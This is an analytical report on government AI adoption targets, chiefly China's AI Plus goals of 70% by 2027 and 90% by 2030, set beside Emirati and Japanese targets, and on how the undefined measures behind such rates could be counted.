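# Government targets for AI adoption: China's 70% goal and the case for maximal uptake

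## What an adoption target is and what it can measure

An AI adoption target is a government's published goal that a certain share or number of people, firms, devices or public offices will use artificial intelligence by a certain year. China's target covers smart terminals (phones, computers, cars, glasses and home appliances with built-in AI functions) and AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with tools as well as answering questions. The United Arab Emirates has a target for its government's work, while South Korea, the European Union and France have targets for firms.

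### Diffusion and productivity

Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention diffusion. It has usually been slow. In the United States electricity took more than 30 years to get from the cities to farm households, and the personal computer, on the mass market from 1981, needed another 20 years to reach most homes. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, set these figures beside the spread of AI, which 40% of American employees used at work in 2025, up from 20% two years before. (Anthropic sells the AI model Claude, so it has an interest in the subject, though the historical figures come from academic work.)

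Part of the delay occurs because firms have to reorganize their work before they benefit from a new technology. This matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most industries use and which lead to further inventions in those industries. Governments that set targets for the whole economy are treating AI as a general-purpose technology.

Governments hope AI adoption will raise productivity, which is commonly measured in two ways. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used, and economists use it as their main measure of efficiency. Suppose ten people make 1,000 units a day, then their firm rents AI software and computers and the same ten make 1,100. Labour productivity has risen by 10%. Total factor productivity has risen by less, because the firm now uses more capital.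 The standard calculation subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs, from output growth. If the firm's use of capital grew by 15% and capital makes up a third of its costs, total factor productivity rose by 10 − 15/3, or 5%.

An adoption target measures the number of users, and there are many steps between using AI and changing either number. Japan has goals for both adoption and outcomes. Its infrastructure ministry wants to cut the number of people on construction sites by at least 30% and raise productivity there one and a half times by fiscal 2040, partly by using AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of ministers on AI. A construction firm could help meet those outcome goals without AI, whereas it could help meet an adoption target by using AI even if it gained nothing from it.

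The effect of AI adoption on economic output is usually estimated rather than measured directly. A footnote in the Japanese Cabinet Office's second *人工知能基本計画（案）*, a draft AI plan from the summer of 2026, gives the government's estimate that faster AI adoption should add 0.2 percentage points to the growth rate of total factor productivity.

### Breadth and depth

The adoption rate, also called the penetration rate, is the number of users divided by the number of possible users. English versions of Chinese documents use both terms to translate 普及率. The rate measures breadth, meaning how many use a technology at all, but not depth, meaning how much each user uses it and for what.

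A Japanese survey from February 2026 measured both how many people used generative AI and how often. Among people in their teens or older, 55% used it, and about 70% of those users did so at least once a week, according to *10代中心55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026), an article on results from a government consumer commission. Weekly users were therefore about 38% of that population. This estimate is rough because the commission questioned equal numbers of users from every age group, although young people are more likely to be users. Still, a minister could truthfully report adoption as either 55% or under 40%, depending on whether less frequent users were counted.

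Adoption rates also don't measure how people use AI or what they use it for, so the depth of use can change while the rate stays the same. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a complete task, with little back and forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They also found that coding made up over half of all use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide.

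### The five parts of a target

Anyone who sets an adoption target has to decide which technology counts, who or what to count, what qualifies as use, what level to reach, and by when. In April 2026, for example, the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates adopted a framework to move 50% of government to "agentic AI" (AI agents) within two years. The technology, level and date are clear enough. The standard for use is fairly demanding on paper, because the prime minister spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making", which ought to rule out a chatbot that helps an official draft letters.

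It is unclear what the target counts. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, from the Dubai Media Office, refers to "sectors and services" in one place and "sectors, services, and operations" in another. At a later government retreat, where the country launched its first four agents (for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support), the Dubai Media Office gave the goal as half of "operations and services", without mentioning sectors. The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. In a government with ten sectors and 100 services in each, one agent in each of five sectors would give 50% by sector and 0.5% by service. In practice the government seems to count services, since the Dubai Media Office reported that the Cabinet had approved a list of services to convert in a first phase. But a count of services would give renewing a licence the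 same weight as auditing a company's taxes.

An adoption figure depends on who is surveyed, even when the question stays the same. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asks people each year whether they use generative AI or have ever used it. The share who had was 9.1% in the survey for fiscal 2023, 26.7% a year later and 58.8% in the latest one, which ran in January and February 2026. The latest survey was the first to include people aged 15 to 19. Without them the figure is 52.2%, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), an article on the ministry's findings, so adding teenagers accounts for more than six points of the rise. The survey left out people over 69 and drew all its respondents from a research company's online panel, and both choices probably push the figure up.

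"Ever used" is also a peculiar definition of use, because someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and disliked it will always count as a user. Apart from sampling error and changes in the population, the rate can only rise, so a government that measures adoption this way will hit almost any target if it waits.

AI companies make similar choices when they compare countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) examines the published figures of three of them. Anthropic counts use of Claude per 100,000 people of working age. OpenAI ranks countries by the number of ChatGPT messages they send per head. Microsoft estimates the percentage of working-age people who use any of a set of generative AI tools, and only this last figure is an adoption rate. The paper compares the figures with each country's "exposure", a score for how much of the work in its mix of jobs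 AI could already speed up. The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A difference of 0.10 between two countries was associated with twelve times as much use of Claude per head, but an adoption rate only 19 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. The apparent size of the AI gap between countries therefore depends on the measure used.

The same work also helps in judging how ambitious a target is. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. In the United States, a goal of 70% of workers using AI would mostly require office staff to start using tools that already suit their jobs. In India, many farmers and manual workers would also have to use AI, though today's AI is less useful for their work. Exposure measures only what is technically possible, and people may find uses that nobody has scored. Even so, the same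 percentage would probably be a more ambitious target in India.

### One hundred firms, three rates

The definition of use probably matters most for firms. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 20 have nobody using AI. In another 50, some employees occasionally ask a chatbot for help, but the firm's processes haven't changed. Another 25 have AI in production, meaning in the regular work of making or delivering what they sell, such as checking parts for defects or answering customers' first emails. The last five use AI in most of their core tasks.

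If any use counts, 80 firms are adopters and the rate is 80%. If only use in production counts, the rate is 30%. If a firm has to use AI in most of its core tasks, it is 5%. All three rates describe the same firms on the same day, so a government with a 70% target could report that it had met the target, was less than halfway there, or had barely begun, depending on the definition it chose.

Counting workers instead of firms changes the rates again. Large firms tend to adopt new technology earlier, so suppose the 30 firms with AI in production employ 60% of all workers. The rate of adoption in production is then 30% by firm and 60% by employment, although many of those workers may never use the system.

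Some surveys record stages of adoption rather than a plain yes or no. *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), presents survey results for firms in Japan, the United States and Germany in five stages: the firm has introduced generative AI, is trying it out, is preparing to use it, plans to look into it, or is merely interested. These stages make it harder to report trials as adoption. They do not measure depth of use, so a firm with one AI tool in one department is in the same top category as a firm that has rebuilt itself around the technology.

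### The S-shaped curve

Adoption seldom rises in a straight line. It starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as it nears a ceiling, and the usual formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. A grows at a rate of r × A × (1 − A/K). One interpretation is that people take up a technology after seeing others use it. Growth is then slow early on, when there are few users to copy, and slow again later, when few people are left to persuade. The product of these two groups is largest at t₀, so adoption grows fastest then.

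With a ceiling of 100% and r equal to 1 per year, adoption grows at 9 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, 25 points at 50%, and 9 points at 90%. Going from 10% to 50% takes 2.2 years, as does going from 50% to 90%. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4 years. If the ceiling is lower, growth peaks at a lower level of adoption. For example, if only 60% of firms could ever have a use for the technology, growth peaks at 30%.

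The Japanese figures show how this can mislead. With teenagers excluded, the three surveys found adoption of 9.1%, 26.7% and 52.2%. The rise of 17.6 points in the first year and 25.5 in the second looks like acceleration. But on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(A/(1 − A)) rises by r every year, and here it rose by about 1.3 and then about 1.1. The underlying speed had, if anything, dropped a little. The yearly gain in points grew because Japan was entering the steep part of the curve.

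Three surveys, each with a margin of error of a few points, would fit many other curves, and nobody knows where adoption will level off. But if the curve did hold at the slower speed, the share of Japanese adults under 70 who have ever used generative AI would pass 80% in the spring of 2027 with no change in policy. A government that sets a target when adoption is around 30% or 40%, for a date two or three years off, can expect adoption to jump whether or not its programmes work. Anyone who wants to credit the policy for the rise has to know what would have happened without it.

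### Targets, forecasts, quotas and duties

The projection to 2027 is a forecast of what will probably happen, and it will turn out right or wrong. A target is what a government wants to happen. The government can set it above the forecast to spur effort, or below it so that it is easier to meet, and readers can seldom tell which from the published number alone.

A quota goes further than a target by assigning an amount to each named body, such as requiring every ministry to hand over half of its own services to agents. A legal duty requires someone to act under a statute, normally with a consequence for failure. Most adoption targets are neither, but the distinctions aren't always clear. The Emirates has not published a number for each minister, but the government will assess ministers and directors general on how fast they adopt the new system, which may feel much like a quota to a minister.

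A 2025 law requires Japan's government to draw up an AI plan but leaves open whether the plan should contain a usage rate. On 6 December 2025, Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported that the draft aimed to raise AI use among the public to 50% at first and eventually to 80%. Neither number appears in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the full text of that first plan. It calls for "most citizens", whatever their age, to try AI, and promises suitable benchmarks later. Ministers approved the plan on 19 December in a ten-minute meeting, and the minutes record no discussion of a rate. The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, came closest when he said he hoped to help make Japan the country with the highest share of AI use in the world. Japan could miss that goal even if its own adoption rose sharply, because the goal also depends on adoption in other countries.

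By February 2026, Japan had passed 50% on the question of whether people had ever used AI. That was within about two months of the plan's adoption, before any of its measures could have had much effect. If the government had not dropped the 50% target, it might have claimed a success that the plan did little to produce.

Japan did keep one numerical target, for the state's own staff. At the December meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to make Gennai, the government's in-house AI system, available to more than 100,000 state employees from May 2026. By the summer, Japan's Cabinet Office put the rollout at 180,000 employees. This target covers only access, the loosest definition of adoption, since an employee can have an account and never use it.

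Loose definitions are especially risky when someone's career depends on the count. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. An Emirati minister judged on speed has a reason to convert the simplest services first, or to relabel existing software as an agent. The Emirati framework also calls for continuous assessment of performance and impact during the rollout, which could catch these practices if the assessors check more than the number of services converted.

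The table lists the Chinese, Emirati and Japanese targets that appear in government documents. It omits Japan's 50% and 80% figures because they do not appear in such documents. The Chinese rows come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which sets out the AI Plus policy. The policy aims to bring AI into every part of the economy and government.

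| Country | Unit | Level | Year | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | New-generation smart terminals, AI agents and other applications | Above 70% | 2027 | Policy opinions addressed to provinces and ministries |
| China | The same | Above 90% | 2030 | The same |
| United Arab Emirates | Government sectors, services and operations using AI agents | 50% | 2028 | Cabinet framework; ministers assessed on adoption |
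| Japan | State employees with access to Gennai | More than 100,000 | 2026 | Prime minister's instruction to ministers |

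## China's 70% and 90% targets

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the best-known adoption target in "opinions" (意见) dated 21 August 2025 and released five days later. The cabinet uses such opinions to tell provinces and ministries what it wants, and leaves them much of the detail. These Opinions cover subjects from farm machinery to the United Nations, but their only numerical goals are adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

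### The target sentence

The sentence about 2027 sets five goals. AI is to reach "broad and deep integration" with six key fields, and the adoption rate of new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications is to pass 70%. The core industries of the "intelligent economy" are to be growing fast, AI is to play a much larger part in public governance, and China is to have a better system for open cooperation on AI. Only the adoption goal is numerical, which is probably why it gets most of the attention.

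The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (民生), governance and global cooperation. Industry includes farms and services as well as factories. Livelihoods covers work, schooling and health care, and governance ranges from city maintenance to pollution control. Global cooperation is mostly diplomacy, such as support for the United Nations' role in governing AI, so it is unclear what an adoption rate would mean there. The Chinese verb phrase for the six fields begins with 率先, "to be first". The more natural reading is that these fields go first and the rest of the economy follows by 2030, when AI is to support development "comprehensively". Some translators instead take it to mean that China will lead other countries or finish early.

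The State Council raises the adoption target to 90% for 2030 and expects the intelligent economy to be a major source of growth by then. It gives no rate for 2035, when China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and "intelligent society" (智能社会), in support of the older goal of basically achieving socialist modernization. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes the 2035 goal as "ubiquitous deployment". The Chinese text doesn't state that goal, though it may well be the intention.

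The clause with the number is short enough to take apart word by word.

| Chinese | English | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 到2027年 | by 2027 | Start or end of the year? |
| 新一代 | new-generation | How recent or capable must a device be? |
| 智能终端 | smart terminals | Which devices belong? |
| 智能体 | AI agents | How much must a program do by itself? |
| 等 | and others, and the like | What else belongs? |
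| 应用 | applications, or use | Is this a third class of things? |
| 普及率超70% | adoption rate above 70% | 70% of what? |

English versions of the clause differ on what the target covers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, includes "agents and other applications". The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions agents but leaves out the other applications. So does the summary on the Chinese government's English website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). News reports often mention only smart terminals, so the target appears to cover only devices. CSET also translates 普及率 as "penetration rate" for 2027 but "adoption rate" for 2030.

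The target's wording is ambiguous partly because 应用 can mean either "application" or "use". Chinese officials often attach it to the word for adoption rate, as in 人工智能技术应用普及率, the adoption rate of AI technology among firms. If 应用 is read that way in the target, the target covers "terminals, agents and the like", with no separate class of applications. Chongqing's government seems to have read it this way. Its 2025 AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, uses the phrase with 应用 in one sentence and without it in a neighbouring one, apparently with the same meaning.

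The difference matters for chatbots because an ordinary chatbot app plainly belongs in "other applications" if that is a class of its own. If it isn't, someone has to decide whether a chatbot is enough like an agent to count. Either way, the word 等 makes the list open-ended.

The list of terminals is also open-ended. In a passage on consumer goods, the State Council's Chinese text lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables, followed by another 等 ("and so on").

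### The missing denominator

The Opinions do not define who counts as a user or a possible user in calculating the rate. In the passage on consumption, terminals are household purchases. In the passage on services, the State Council wants terminals and agents widely used in software, finance, law, transport, logistics and other trades. The natural unit there would be a firm or a worker. The State Council also wants cities to plan for the spread of new terminals. The 70% could therefore be a share of people, households, firms or devices.

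Whoever measures adoption must also decide how to combine terminals and agents into one rate. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 own an AI terminal, 40 use an agent, and 25 do both. Counting everyone who does either gives 75%, which would meet the 70% target. Counting only those who do both gives 25%, and averaging the two separate rates gives 50%.

The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney noted after the release that there was no guidance on how to measure penetration, and officials do not appear to have published a method since. The best later evidence comes from Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people. In July 2026 its government issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), an AI plan whose table of 13 indicators includes this same adoption rate, with a goal of 90% for 2030.

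The table's column for 2025 levels lists 392 AI companies and 85 high-quality datasets in Chongqing, but only a dash for the adoption rate. Elsewhere in the plan, the city promises to build a system for monitoring key AI indicators "according to national arrangements" (按照国家部署). Eleven months after the Opinions, one of China's largest cities had adopted the target without a starting figure and was apparently waiting for Beijing to explain how to measure it.

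### What the official figures count

Other adoption figures come mainly from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which surveys internet use for the state. The NDRC is the state planning agency, and the Opinions make it the coordinator of AI Plus. The table compares these figures, and simple calculations based on them, with the 70% goal.

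| What is counted | Latest figure | Position against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries" (NDRC) | Over 80%, late 2026 | Met |
| Internet users who use generative AI (calculated from CNNIC) | About 62%, June 2026 | Near |
| All people who use generative AI (CNNIC) | Over 50%, June 2026 | Fairly near |
| Industrial firms using large models and agents (IDC, cited by CNNIC) | 47.5%, 2025 | Uncertain |
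| Larger manufacturers using AI (MIIT) | Over 30%, late 2026 | Distant |
| People who use a mobile device's built-in AI assistant (calculated from CNNIC) | About 18%, December 2025 | Distant |

The top figure is the least informative. An NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, discussed AI's progress at a press conference in late 2026, and Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gives the commission's "overall penetration rate" for key industries as over 80%. By this measure, China would have met its 2027 goal a year early, but Xinhua defines neither term and does not connect the figure with the target. If the NDRC counts industries, one where a few leading firms use AI counts as much as one where every firm does. If it counts firms, the result depends on which industries are "key", and planners may well have picked those where AI was already common.

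MIIT's figure for manufacturers is much lower. It covers "above-scale" firms, which have enough revenue that they must report to the statistics bureau, so it leaves out small workshops. In March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that over 30% of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). The ministry's chief engineer gave "over 30%" for above-scale manufacturers in July, according to *制造业AI应用普及率超30%，智能终端加快走向消费市场* (2026), from the trade site 家电网. Another MIIT official, Wei Wei, repeated the figure in December in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Because officials have given the same minimum for a year, readers can't tell whether adoption has grown, since 31% and 39% are both over 30%. But if the true figure is anywhere near 30%, manufacturers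 are less than halfway to the goal.

The estimate from IDC, a market research firm, makes this harder to interpret. IDC puts the share of Chinese industrial firms using large models and agents at 9.6% in 2024 and 47.5% in 2025. Large models and agents are only some of the AI a factory might use (a camera that spots faulty parts may involve neither), so this rate should be lower than MIIT's. It is higher, so the two cannot describe the same firms under the same standard of use. IDC may have surveyed bigger firms or counted trials. Its estimate does at least cover agents, as the target does, and the NDRC published it three days after the release of the Opinions.

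The most detailed source on individual use is CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a statistical report on the Chinese internet. CNNIC telephones residents of mainland China aged six and over and counts as a user anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months. It reports users as a share of the whole population. This measure is stricter than Japan's "ever used" question because it excludes people who stopped using generative AI more than six months ago. The rate was 17.7% in December 2024, 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8%, or 602 million people, in December 2025.

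CNNIC announced more than 700 million users and a rate above 50% for June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The user figure deserves a little more caution than the earlier ones because Xinhua's Chinese story, Wang Sibei's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), presents it as an estimate (据测算). CCTV News's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) lists the uses that CNNIC published with it: 76.0% of users ask questions, 47.8% make or edit pictures and video, 37.6% work on text and 32.5% produce work summaries, minutes or slides. All four percentages match the December 2025 survey to the decimal, so CNNIC probably reused at least some of the older data.

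Using generative AI is also different from using an agent. CNNIC counts someone who asks a chatbot a question every few months as a user, even if the chatbot only answers, so its count probably exceeds the number of people who use agents. But it could miss people who talk to their car or television without thinking of it as generative AI. Use is often light, too. CNNIC cites data from the analytics firm QuestMobile that people who used AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes a month on them, less than five minutes a day.

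Still, the best-supported reading is that the 70% target refers to a share of the population. Geopolitechs interpreted the 2027 goal as making AI a daily necessity for over 70% of people in China. In November 2026, MIIT said AI adoption was speeding up and cited CNNIC's figure of over 50% as evidence, in a statement carried by Sina Finance's *目前我国生成式人工智能产品应用普及率已超50%* (2026). The ministry did not link that figure to the target either, but it was the only adoption rate in the statement.

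### The population reading: 280 million more users

Seventy percent of China's 1.4 billion people is 980 million. China had about 700 million users in June 2026. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, it has 18 months to add another 280 million, or about 93 million every six months. In the first half of 2026, the number grew by at least 98 million, from 602 million to over 700 million. At that pace, China would have around 994 million users by the deadline, slightly more than the target.

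A logistic curve like the one fitted to Japan's surveys gives a similar answer. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(A/(1 − A)), where A is the adoption rate, was −0.29 in December 2025, when A was 42.8%, and 0 in June 2026 if A was exactly 50%. If it keeps rising by 0.29 every half-year, it will reach 0.87 in December 2027, which corresponds to an adoption rate of 70.5%. With a ceiling of 80%, roughly the share of the population that CNNIC counts as internet users, the same method gives 67%.

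These projections are sensitive to the June figure. If the true rate in June was 51%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% gives almost 74% instead of 70.5%. But all the projections are close to the target, which suggests that 70% is about what a forecaster would have expected from the recent trend. It would be hard to credit AI Plus with reaching the target, especially since more than half of the rise since December 2024 came in the first half of 2025, before the State Council issued the Opinions.

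The age of internet users is a reason to expect slower growth. CNNIC counted 1.125 billion internet users in December 2025, of whom 15.4%, or about 173 million, were 60 or older. Only 31 million of them had used AI, up about 9 million in six months. At that pace, about 68 million would have used it by the end of 2027. Meeting the 70% target would then require 912 million users under 60, or 96% of all internet users in that age range, including children from the age of six. Older people may start to join faster, especially if AI reaches them through televisions and phones they already own, but otherwise the target looks rather harder to reach than the curves suggest.

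The 90% goal is even harder to reach. It would require 1.26 billion AI users by 2030, 135 million more than the number of people online at the end of 2025. China gained only 17 million internet users that year. At that rate, it would need almost eight years to bring enough people online, let alone persuade them to use AI.

A change of method could remove much of this problem. CNNIC's usual count puts internet use at 80.1% of the population. An appendix to the same report gives 91.8% for "individuals using the internet", an indicator that CNNIC calculated with reference to how other countries report to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The difference of about 12 points comes from the method of counting.

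The government could also measure adoption as a share of internet users instead of the whole population. The 700 million AI users in June 2026 were about 62% of the people online at the end of 2025. Reaching 70% would take 788 million users, 88 million more. At the pace of early 2026, China would pass the target around the end of the year, about 12 months before the deadline.

### Devices and the GB/Z 177 standard

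If the target is mainly about terminals, the available figures are less helpful. Wei Wei of MIIT reported that more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, were shipped in the first half of 2026. Shipments count only new devices, whereas an adoption rate normally describes all devices in use. In China, 1.12 billion people go online by phone. Even if every device shipped had been a phone sold in China to a different person, the shipments would have reached only 9% of those people. At that rate, shipments over 2026 and 2027 would reach 36%.

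Devices sold before 2026 would raise that share, and exports and repeat buyers would lower it. The government could get a much higher number by using the share of new sales. If 70% of the phones sold in 2027 had AI functions, China would meet the target while most people still carried older phones.

MIIT's November 2026 statement does not include an adoption rate for devices. The ministry counted over 20 new AI phones and computers launched in the third quarter, and reported that sales of smart glasses on major platforms in the first nine months were 2.1 times those of the same period a year earlier. It also counted more than 1.35 billion devices in the ecosystem of OpenHarmony, a Chinese open-source operating system. That is nearly one per person, so counting every connected device would produce a very high adoption rate, though the term "new-generation" presumably rules this out.

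CNNIC's survey has the closest thing to a count of people using AI through a terminal. In December 2025, 41.4% of generative AI users used an assistant that the manufacturer had built into a mobile device. That is about 249 million people, or 18% of the population. Average use of phone makers' assistants was only 5.7 minutes a month.

On 8 May 2026 MIIT, the Ministry of Commerce and the State Administration for Market Regulation published GB/Z 177-2026, a nine-part series of standards for deciding which devices are intelligent, and how intelligent. Two parts set out the general framework and requirements for AI terminals. The other seven each cover one type of product: mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards,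 describes four levels, L1 to L4. The same labels apply to every product, but the tests and thresholds depend on the device's hardware and on whether its AI runs on the device or in the cloud. The standard-setters have not yet defined L4 and will do so when the technology is more mature.

Whether China meets a device target could depend on which level counts as adoption. In a hypothetical stock of 1,000 devices, 300 fall short of L1, 400 reach only L1, 250 reach L2 and 50 reach L3. The adoption rate is 70% if L1 is enough, 30% if a device needs L2, and 5% if it needs L3. The rate also depends on whether the government counts households or devices. A household with an AI phone, an old television and an old speaker would count as having adopted AI, though only a third of its devices would.

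Cloud services complicate the count further. If a phone can earn a grade with AI that runs in the cloud, a software update might allow millions of old phones to qualify, and adoption would jump without any new sales. Whether this happens depends on how the tests treat devices already in use.

GB/Z 177 is a guidance document, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. MIIT wants leading companies to try it first and plans a catalogue of AI terminals based on the standard. SESEC expects these steps to give the grades informal influence over which products do well in the market. The catalogue could also supply the missing definition of a new-generation terminal. The standard has no part yet for robots or most household appliances, although the State Council's list includes robots and smart-home devices. For cars, it covers only the cockpit. MIIT intends to extend the system to all types of terminal,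 but it would still define only the devices in the target. The agents and "others" would need a separate test.

Chongqing may already be moving towards this definition. The national target refers to "smart terminals" (智能终端), as did the city's December 2025 action plan. The indicator in its July 2026 plan, issued two months after the standard, instead covers "AI terminals" (人工智能终端), the term used in GB/Z 177. The change may be only stylistic, but taken literally it would narrow the count to devices that the standard can grade.

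### Signal or obligation

Analysts disagree about how seriously officials have to take the targets. Arcesati considers the rates aspirational, not performance indicators that officials can act on. She cites other observers who regard them as signals to party cadres and companies about where the central government wants effort to go, while ministries and provinces write the detailed plans. On this view, the missing denominator matters little because the central government doesn't intend to calculate the rates.

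USSC puts more weight on the date, arguing that the tight timeline gives institutions across China a reason to start AI projects at once, even though there is no guidance on measurement. The NDRC encouraged that urgency. Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reports that three days after the release, Huo Fupeng, who heads the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, called the next one to two years a "critical window" and urged the whole of society to mobilize resources.

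On paper, Arcesati has the better case. Chinese plans distinguish between binding indicators (约束性), which a government commits to achieving, and expected ones (预期性), which it hopes to reach largely through the market. In Chongqing's 2026 plan, the adoption rate is an expected indicator. The binding ones concern safety. Illegal information may make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass content checks. A note under the table says the indicators serve only to guide development and inform policy.

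National documents show the same pattern. The Opinions, unlike the Emirati framework, contain no provision for assessing officials on adoption. The government's 2026 work report includes a line on promoting new-generation terminals and agents faster, but it gives no percentage. 赛迪研究院, a research institute under MIIT, quoted that line when the device standard came out.

Yet Chongqing's targets suggest that some officials feel pressure to do more than follow a signal. In its action plan of December 2025, the city promised to pass 70% in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% in 2027. The Opinions did not require this. If the city had seen the national target only as a signal of priorities, it could have copied it or left it out, because the State Council allows local governments to adapt the policy to their own conditions. Raising the target makes more sense if local leaders expect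 their superiors to compare them with other places. However, one city is weak evidence, and Chongqing's target for 2030 is the same as the national one, 90%.

Showing that officials must meet the target would require a case in which someone's career or budget suffered because adoption was too low, and neither Arcesati nor USSC offers one. The evidence is consistent with the target being a signal, which ambitious local governments have turned into a competition. Such a signal is weaker than a quota but can still affect what those governments do.

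The national rate has no definition, so it is hard to manipulate directly. The risk is that local officials will manipulate whatever they count instead, such as agents launched or devices sold. In Xinhua's December article, Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy warned against jumping on the bandwagon and putting concepts before results in education, health care and public governance. Arcesati would judge success by output per worker in each industry, since the number of installed robots can keep rising even if productivity doesn't.

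Chongqing will be an early test because its deadline for reaching 70% is the end of December 2026. Its latest plan includes neither a baseline nor a method that anyone outside the city government could use to check the result.

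## How Chinese ministries and cities carry out the target

Chongqing copied the national percentage into its own plans, but most ministries and local governments have translated AI Plus into targets for things they can count and deliver by a deadline, such as agents, datasets, model factories and phones. These targets are easier to check than a 70% adoption rate that nobody has defined. But they don't show the adoption rate, because they mostly count what officials and firms have produced rather than the share of people or firms using it.

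### From the Five-Year Plan to the ministries

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the main policy document for 2026 to 2030, gave AI Plus more weight. It came out in March 2026, about seven months after the State Council's Opinions on AI Plus. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, found 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, and a separate action plan for AI Plus. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute highlighted what the state is to provide, including computing clusters, industry datasets and cheaper computing for small firms. He also thinks five-year plans have become high-level guidance, which leaves ministries to decide how much of this to deliver.

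MIIT, the industry ministry, has set the most numerical targets. In January 2026 it and seven other agencies published opinions on "AI + Manufacturing", available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 the agencies want 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. A scenario (场景) is a specific job or setting for a technology, such as spotting faulty welds on a car production line. A benchmark enterprise is a model for other firms to copy, so the 1,000 will do little to raise the adoption rate unless other firms follow them. The agencies also promised a system of metrics for monitoring AI use, which might eventually provide an adoption rate for manufacturers.

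The ministry's software plan of September 2026 comes closer to an adoption target. MIIT wants to extend AI coding tools and development platforms to more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). The goal covers only firms above an official size threshold. ChinaTechNews' *China Sets 2030 Targets to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Integration* (2026) describes the tools as "covering" the 20,000 firms, which could mean that every programmer uses them or that each firm has bought one licence.

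MIIT does set percentage targets for other technologies. It wants the penetration rate of industrial internet platforms, the online systems that connect factory machines and their data, to pass 55% by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan to boost high-quality development of industrial internet platforms* (2026). The ministry therefore has no objection to percentage targets in general, and may lack an agreed way to calculate a rate for AI.

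| MIIT plan | Year | What officials count |
|---|---|---|
| AI + Manufacturing | 2027 | 1,000 agents, 1,000 benchmark enterprises, 500 scenarios, 100 datasets |
| AI + Software | 2028 | 20,000 firms covered, 100 agent applications, 100 upgrade projects, at least 5 open-source projects |
| Industrial internet platforms | 2028 | Over 450 platforms, over 120 million connected devices, penetration above 55% |

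The Ministry of Commerce and seven other ministries set a vaguer goal for consumers. Their plan, dated 9 June 2026, promises to bring AI into 千家万户 and 千商万店, literally "a thousand families, ten thousand households" and "a thousand merchants, ten thousand shops". This is an idiomatic way of saying "everywhere", but Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, translates it as "tens of millions" of each, and Xu (2026), in *China plans to embed AI in consumer goods and services*, as "millions". The plan's 17 measures promote AI phones, glasses, household robots and connected cars. Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026) treats the plan as the demand side of AI Plus because it relies on subsidies, finance and infrastructure to get people to buy.

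### What a province had to deliver in 2026

In April 2026, MIIT and the National Data Administration gave every province quotas, which set minimum amounts to deliver. The campaign, called "model-data resonance" (模数共振), aims to make AI models and data resources work together (Tang, 2026, *New AI Model-data Resonance Initiative Launched*). It covers 20 industries, from steel to network security.

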